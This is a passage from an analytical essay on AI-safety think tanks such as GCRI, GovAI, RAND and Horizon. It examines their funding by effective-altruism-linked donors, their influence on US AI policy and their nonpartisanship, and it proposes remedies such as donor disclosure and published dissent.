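Many people in this circle have links to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to a charity that Ord and William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, founded in 2009 for people who pledge a tenth of their income. GovAI now collects donations through that charity.

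People with a shared outlook can still disagree about important questions. Baum has studied the danger of an AI takeover since 2011 and doubts that one is imminent, though the remaining uncertainty worries him. A shared outlook does more harm when everyone makes the same assumption, because nobody thinks to check it.

### GCRI's finances

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) was founded to work on all catastrophic risks together, but few donors wanted to pay for that, so most of its leaders were paid to work on one risk, AI. GCRI ran on about $140,000 in 2018, an amount GovAI spent every four or five days in 2025. GCRI then asked for $1.5 million to pay its three leaders for three years and leave a little for growth. When it announced the appeal, it had raised $250,000, which would cover two of the three for a year of research and outreach on AI.

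GCRI grew for a time. By June 2022 it had received nearly $450,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum's *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute*, and its core team peaked at five in 2021–22. But money remained short. Robert de Neufville, one of its three leaders, wrote with regret in one appeal to would-be collaborators that GCRI could not afford to pay them.

In late 2024 Tony Barrett, a catastrophic risk expert who co-founded GCRI and directed its research, left for a post at the Department of Homeland Security, where he advises on risks to critical infrastructure. His departure reduced GCRI's core team to one person.

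Baum blamed GCRI's small size on both the demand for work on single risks and his own decisions. In the institute's 2024 report he took "full responsibility" for its size and admitted that he had put off much of the work of building it up. He did not say which decisions had done the most harm, so outsiders cannot tell how much better GCRI might have done under someone else.

His complaint about demand is easier to check. GovAI spent about $6 million in 2024, so some donors had money for this field. Founders Pledge's programme on catastrophic risk received $10.8 million in 2025, but it concentrated on rivalry between the great powers. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks* says that where suitable projects did not exist, "we helped to create them". Donors like these can shape a field's agenda by deciding which studies get done, even if they don't interfere in any of them.

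GCRI was still active in 2026, with Baum in charge. In March it published a symposium on world peace, and in August it published a report on militaries and catastrophic risk that Baum wrote with four specialists in military affairs and security. His website, Baum (2026), lists plenty of new work but no new core staff, so GCRI appears not to have rebuilt its team yet.

An institute this small has little to lose by speaking out, and Baum has become more outspoken. But he has no colleagues on the core team to tell him when he is wrong, which is a weakness in an independent institute.

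### The criticism in Washington

Most of the public criticism has concerned Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supplied most of the $7 billion it has given away, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that Open Philanthropy has spent more than $580 million on AI safety.

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. According to Lazzaro's (2023) summary of the findings, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, the three senators closest to the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, on AI legislation each had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. A fellow in a fourth senator's office had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that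 the fellows would steer Congress towards distant dangers and away from rules that would restrict AI companies immediately.

The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places technical experts in government. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said that Horizon was separate and that Open Philanthropy had played no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. He acknowledged that Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy.

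Politico's reporting, as Lazzaro describes it, shows who paid the fellows and where they worked, but it does not identify a clause in a bill that would have been different without them. Critics of donor influence have the same difficulty proving an effect on policy as think tanks that boast of their success.

The evidence about RAND is stronger. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts for President Biden's executive order on AI, especially for its safety section. Drafts are better evidence than similar wording because they show how the ideas could have reached the final text. Cruz also wrote in his letter that the order included all six recommendations a RAND official had made to a Senate subcommittee about six weeks earlier. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.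 RAND also said its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had no role in writing the order.

Think tanks usually exaggerate their influence, but here RAND's critics claimed more influence for it than RAND did. Cruz had his own reasons for doing so. In his letter, he linked the order to what he called a government campaign to censor Americans, and argued that established AI companies would benefit from the new rules. As evidence of RAND's ties to those companies, he described Matheny as one of five trustees overseeing Anthropic, but Matheny had left the trust in December 2023, nine months before the letter.

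Cruz thought the rules would shield large companies from competition, while the critics in Politico's reporting thought the fellows would help those companies avoid regulation. Donors could conceivably want either outcome, but the two would require different policies.

Horizon drew more criticism in 2025. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* noted that Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had hosted a fellow and later introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign buyers for advanced chips. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked if the fellow had helped with the bill. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called such placements a conflict of interest. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, does not select fellows for their opinions,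 and lets the host office direct their work. A source close to Horizon said the fellows held a wide range of views and some had publicly criticised apocalyptic arguments about AI.

In April 2026 the Examiner reported on Ben Buchanan, whom Matheny had hired from CSET to work on AI policy in the Biden White House. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Buchanan said he had followed every legal and ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The documents partly support him, because they show that the federal government reimbursed Georgetown each month for the salary it kept paying him. Open Philanthropy was therefore not ultimately paying him for his government work.

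The Examiner also acknowledged that CSET's donors may not have dictated anything, since donors often support people who already agree with them. Most donor influence probably works this way. A foundation that funds twenty people worried about AI doesn't need to tell them what to write, and someone who worries more about asteroids or job losses may never get the fellowship. Levine's denial and the critics' complaint can therefore both be correct.

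In 2024 Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that without the people his organization had funded, "policymakers would have been slower to act" on AI.

Critics widened their attack in September 2026. Crozier (2026) objected in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that Anthropic's allies were financing organisations that warn about AI. Pentagon officials, including Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, denounced effective altruism by name. In the interview with Smith, published earlier that month, Berger had said that Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and had less personal stake in the companies' rivalries than others.

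AI companies and their investors spend much more on politics directly. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million that AI developers and a few prominent executives and investors gave to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. That is about fifteen times what GovAI spent in 2025. The donors, who include Anthropic and OpenAI, hope to elect candidates who will support their preferred policies. Anyone worried about private money in AI policy should probably look at these donations first, though they do not excuse a think tank's conflicts of interest.

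### Nonpartisanship in practice

Horizon tries to be nonpartisan by placing fellows with both parties. The Examiner counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The conservative Heritage Foundation has also taken fellows.

Politicians may still associate such organisations with one side. A 2024 survey quoted by Forlini found that 70% of effective altruists lean left, and Moskovitz pledged $20 million to help defeat Donald Trump in 2016. A Republican staffer who knows both facts has a reason to check a think tank's paper more carefully, although neither fact shows that the paper is biased. Members of Congress tend to cite think tanks along party lines, so officials are unlikely to ignore such associations.

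RAND's work on the executive order was the ordinary technical help it gives administrations of both parties. The drawback was that the order was one president's policy, and a RAND paper warned in April 2024 that his successor could overturn it. Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) calls itself nonpartisan on its website. In July 2026 its director wrote that the Trump administration was "a major problem" for both democracy and catastrophic risk, although he traced many of the causes to the 1970s. He has also proposed a political programme that he calls "democratic welfarism". These views do not make GCRI part of the Democratic Party, and a scholar who thinks a government is raising catastrophic risk should be able to say so. But officials in that government are unlikely to ask him for advice. A think tank that works mainly by briefing officials could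 not easily be so frank, and might be tempted to leave the same conclusion out of its reports.

### Advocates and honest brokers

A paper can favour one policy regardless of who paid for it. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguished four roles for experts. A pure scientist publishes findings and leaves others to use them. A science arbiter answers officials' factual questions. An issue advocate argues for one option, which narrows the choice. An honest broker sets out the options and what each would do, which widens the choice or at least clarifies it. An advocate would recommend one restaurant to a hungry visitor, while an honest broker would hand over a guide to all the restaurants in town.

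Pielke objects mainly to "stealth" advocacy, in which an expert promotes a policy while appearing only to report the science. He does not object to open advocacy. He also thinks honest brokering usually takes a group of experts with different views, because one person tends to leave out options they dislike.

In GovAI's 2025 report *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Oliver Ritchie, Markus Anderljung and Tom Rachman trace how British policy on AI developed, which is close to the work of an arbiter. They then propose a flexible, principles-based regulator for advanced AI development, which makes them issue advocates on this question. They do so openly, since GovAI states the proposal in its summary.

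An honest broker would have compared the regulator with the main alternatives. Britain could leave AI to its existing regulators, pass a disclosure law like California's, give ministers the emergency powers that CLTR wants, or require companies to get a licence before training a very large model. For each option, officials would need to know the cost, which companies it covers, how soon it could start and how it might go wrong. A minister who had ruled out any new regulator could still use such a report, but would find a report that mainly proposed one much less useful.

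A think tank could also act as an honest broker across several publications, even if each one argued for something. GovAI has not obviously done this. In the same year, Peter Wills, another GovAI researcher, argued for regulatory supervision of AI developers, which would complement a new regulator rather than offer an alternative to it. GovAI did act as an arbiter when it compared the cost of building data centres in the United States and the United Arab Emirates. It found that total costs were similar and cautioned that public data were sparse.

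### Does an extreme danger justify advocacy?

The best argument for advocacy is that a neutral list of options favours doing nothing, because officials are busy and the status quo requires no vote, budget or new staff. A researcher who has good reason to think that a laboratory could cause a pandemic may be avoiding responsibility by offering a balanced list of seven options.

The people who would benefit most also cannot lobby, because many have not been born and the rest do not know they are in danger. Companies on the other side of the argument already have advocates. Berger told Smith that philanthropy should support causes that have "a strong ethical argument" but no majority of voters or market behind them.

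Baum has spent a career advising officials, but he now thinks that experts who quietly give governments politically neutral advice cut ordinary citizens out and leave nobody ready to resist when officials go wrong. He would rather help citizens organise. His best example is the 1980s campaign for nuclear arms control, which he credits with helping to end the Cold War, though historians would weigh that campaign against Soviet economic trouble and Mikhail Gorbachev's own choices. Baum also admits that citizens can campaign for the wrong thing, and he thinks opponents of nuclear power have misjudged its risks.

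The case against advocacy starts from the same enormous stakes. A one-in-a-million chance of saving 8 billion people is worth 8,000 expected lives:

0.000001 × 8 billion = 8,000

That reasoning seems to justify almost any tactic with a slight chance of success, including dropping a caveat or overstating a number, so an advocate who accepts it has no natural point at which to stop.

Advocates may also choose the wrong measure, because the evidence on catastrophic risks is poor and a measure against one danger can increase another. If a small group with similar views has removed the alternatives before officials see them, the mistake may go unnoticed. Another objection is that this influence is undemocratic, because a law on AI affects everyone but a few very rich people decide which experts can afford to spend years arguing about it.

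The case for advocacy is strongest when the question is whether to act at all. Experts who agree that a danger is serious should say so plainly and ask for a decision by a particular date. The case for advocating a particular measure is weaker, because experts' estimates often differ. Righetti and the six expert reviewers, for example, would agree on the $1 billion safeguard but not on the $5 billion one. An honest expert could campaign for the first but would have to present the second as an open question.

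### Remedies

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. GovAI could add a table to its annual report showing how much each large donor gave, and state whether it accepts money from AI companies. CLTR could name the foundation that gave it over £1 million, if the foundation agrees. Readers could then judge the risk of bias, although disclosure would not make a think tank less dependent on a single donor.

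More varied funding would reduce the dependence, and some is arriving. In an interview with Stanford PACS (2026), Tuna said Coefficient had directed over $200 million in 2025 from donors other than herself and Moskovitz. Berger's comparisons with the Gates Foundation imply that Coefficient spent roughly $800 million to $1 billion that year, so the other donors supplied perhaps a fifth to a quarter of the total.

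But even when a think tank has many donors, their fortunes can rise and fall together. Berger told Smith that new AI fortunes might add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, pointed out that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on those companies' valuations. Anthropic has since gone public, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Pirate Wires expects much of the new AI money to pass through Coefficient and Longview, which both fund GovAI.

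Older donors may be exposed to AI too. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects this of both Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the CSER co-founder who provides most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money. Chen also asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80% of their value within two years, and one commenter passes on an AI model's estimate of 10%. Suppose a think tank has three equal donors, each with a 10% chance of having to stop giving. The chance that it loses all three is:

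separate fortunes: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

fortunes that all depend on AI: up to 10%

A think tank with three donors whose wealth depends on AI may therefore not be much safer than one with a single donor. It also has a financial interest in the success of the companies it criticises.

A think tank is less likely to lose all its small donors at once, but they do not give enough. In 2025, 2,171 people gave $1.5 million to Longview Philanthropy's public fund for emerging dangers, which would run GovAI for six to seven weeks. Government contracts could supply much more, but would make think tanks dependent on government, as RAND already is. Money from a foundation with no particular interest in AI would help most, because it would also bring in a funder with a different outlook.

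Changing a think tank's funding will not make its board or research team argue with itself, but publishing dissent might. A think tank could invite a well-informed opponent to write two pages for the end of each major report and print them unedited. *From Turing to Tomorrow* could have ended with a case for leaving AI to Britain's existing regulators. The think tank could still choose a weak opponent, but readers would be able to see that it had.

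Outside review before publication catches a different kind of mistake, such as a probability that is too high. Righetti published his reviewers' much lower estimates, which is more than most think tanks do. But he chose the reviewers himself, and they commented on a question he had already framed. Nobody had asked them whether lone attackers were the right danger to study, or whether the money would have been better spent on natural pandemics. A reviewer from a health ministry, with a fixed budget and no interest in AI, would probably have raised the spending question first.
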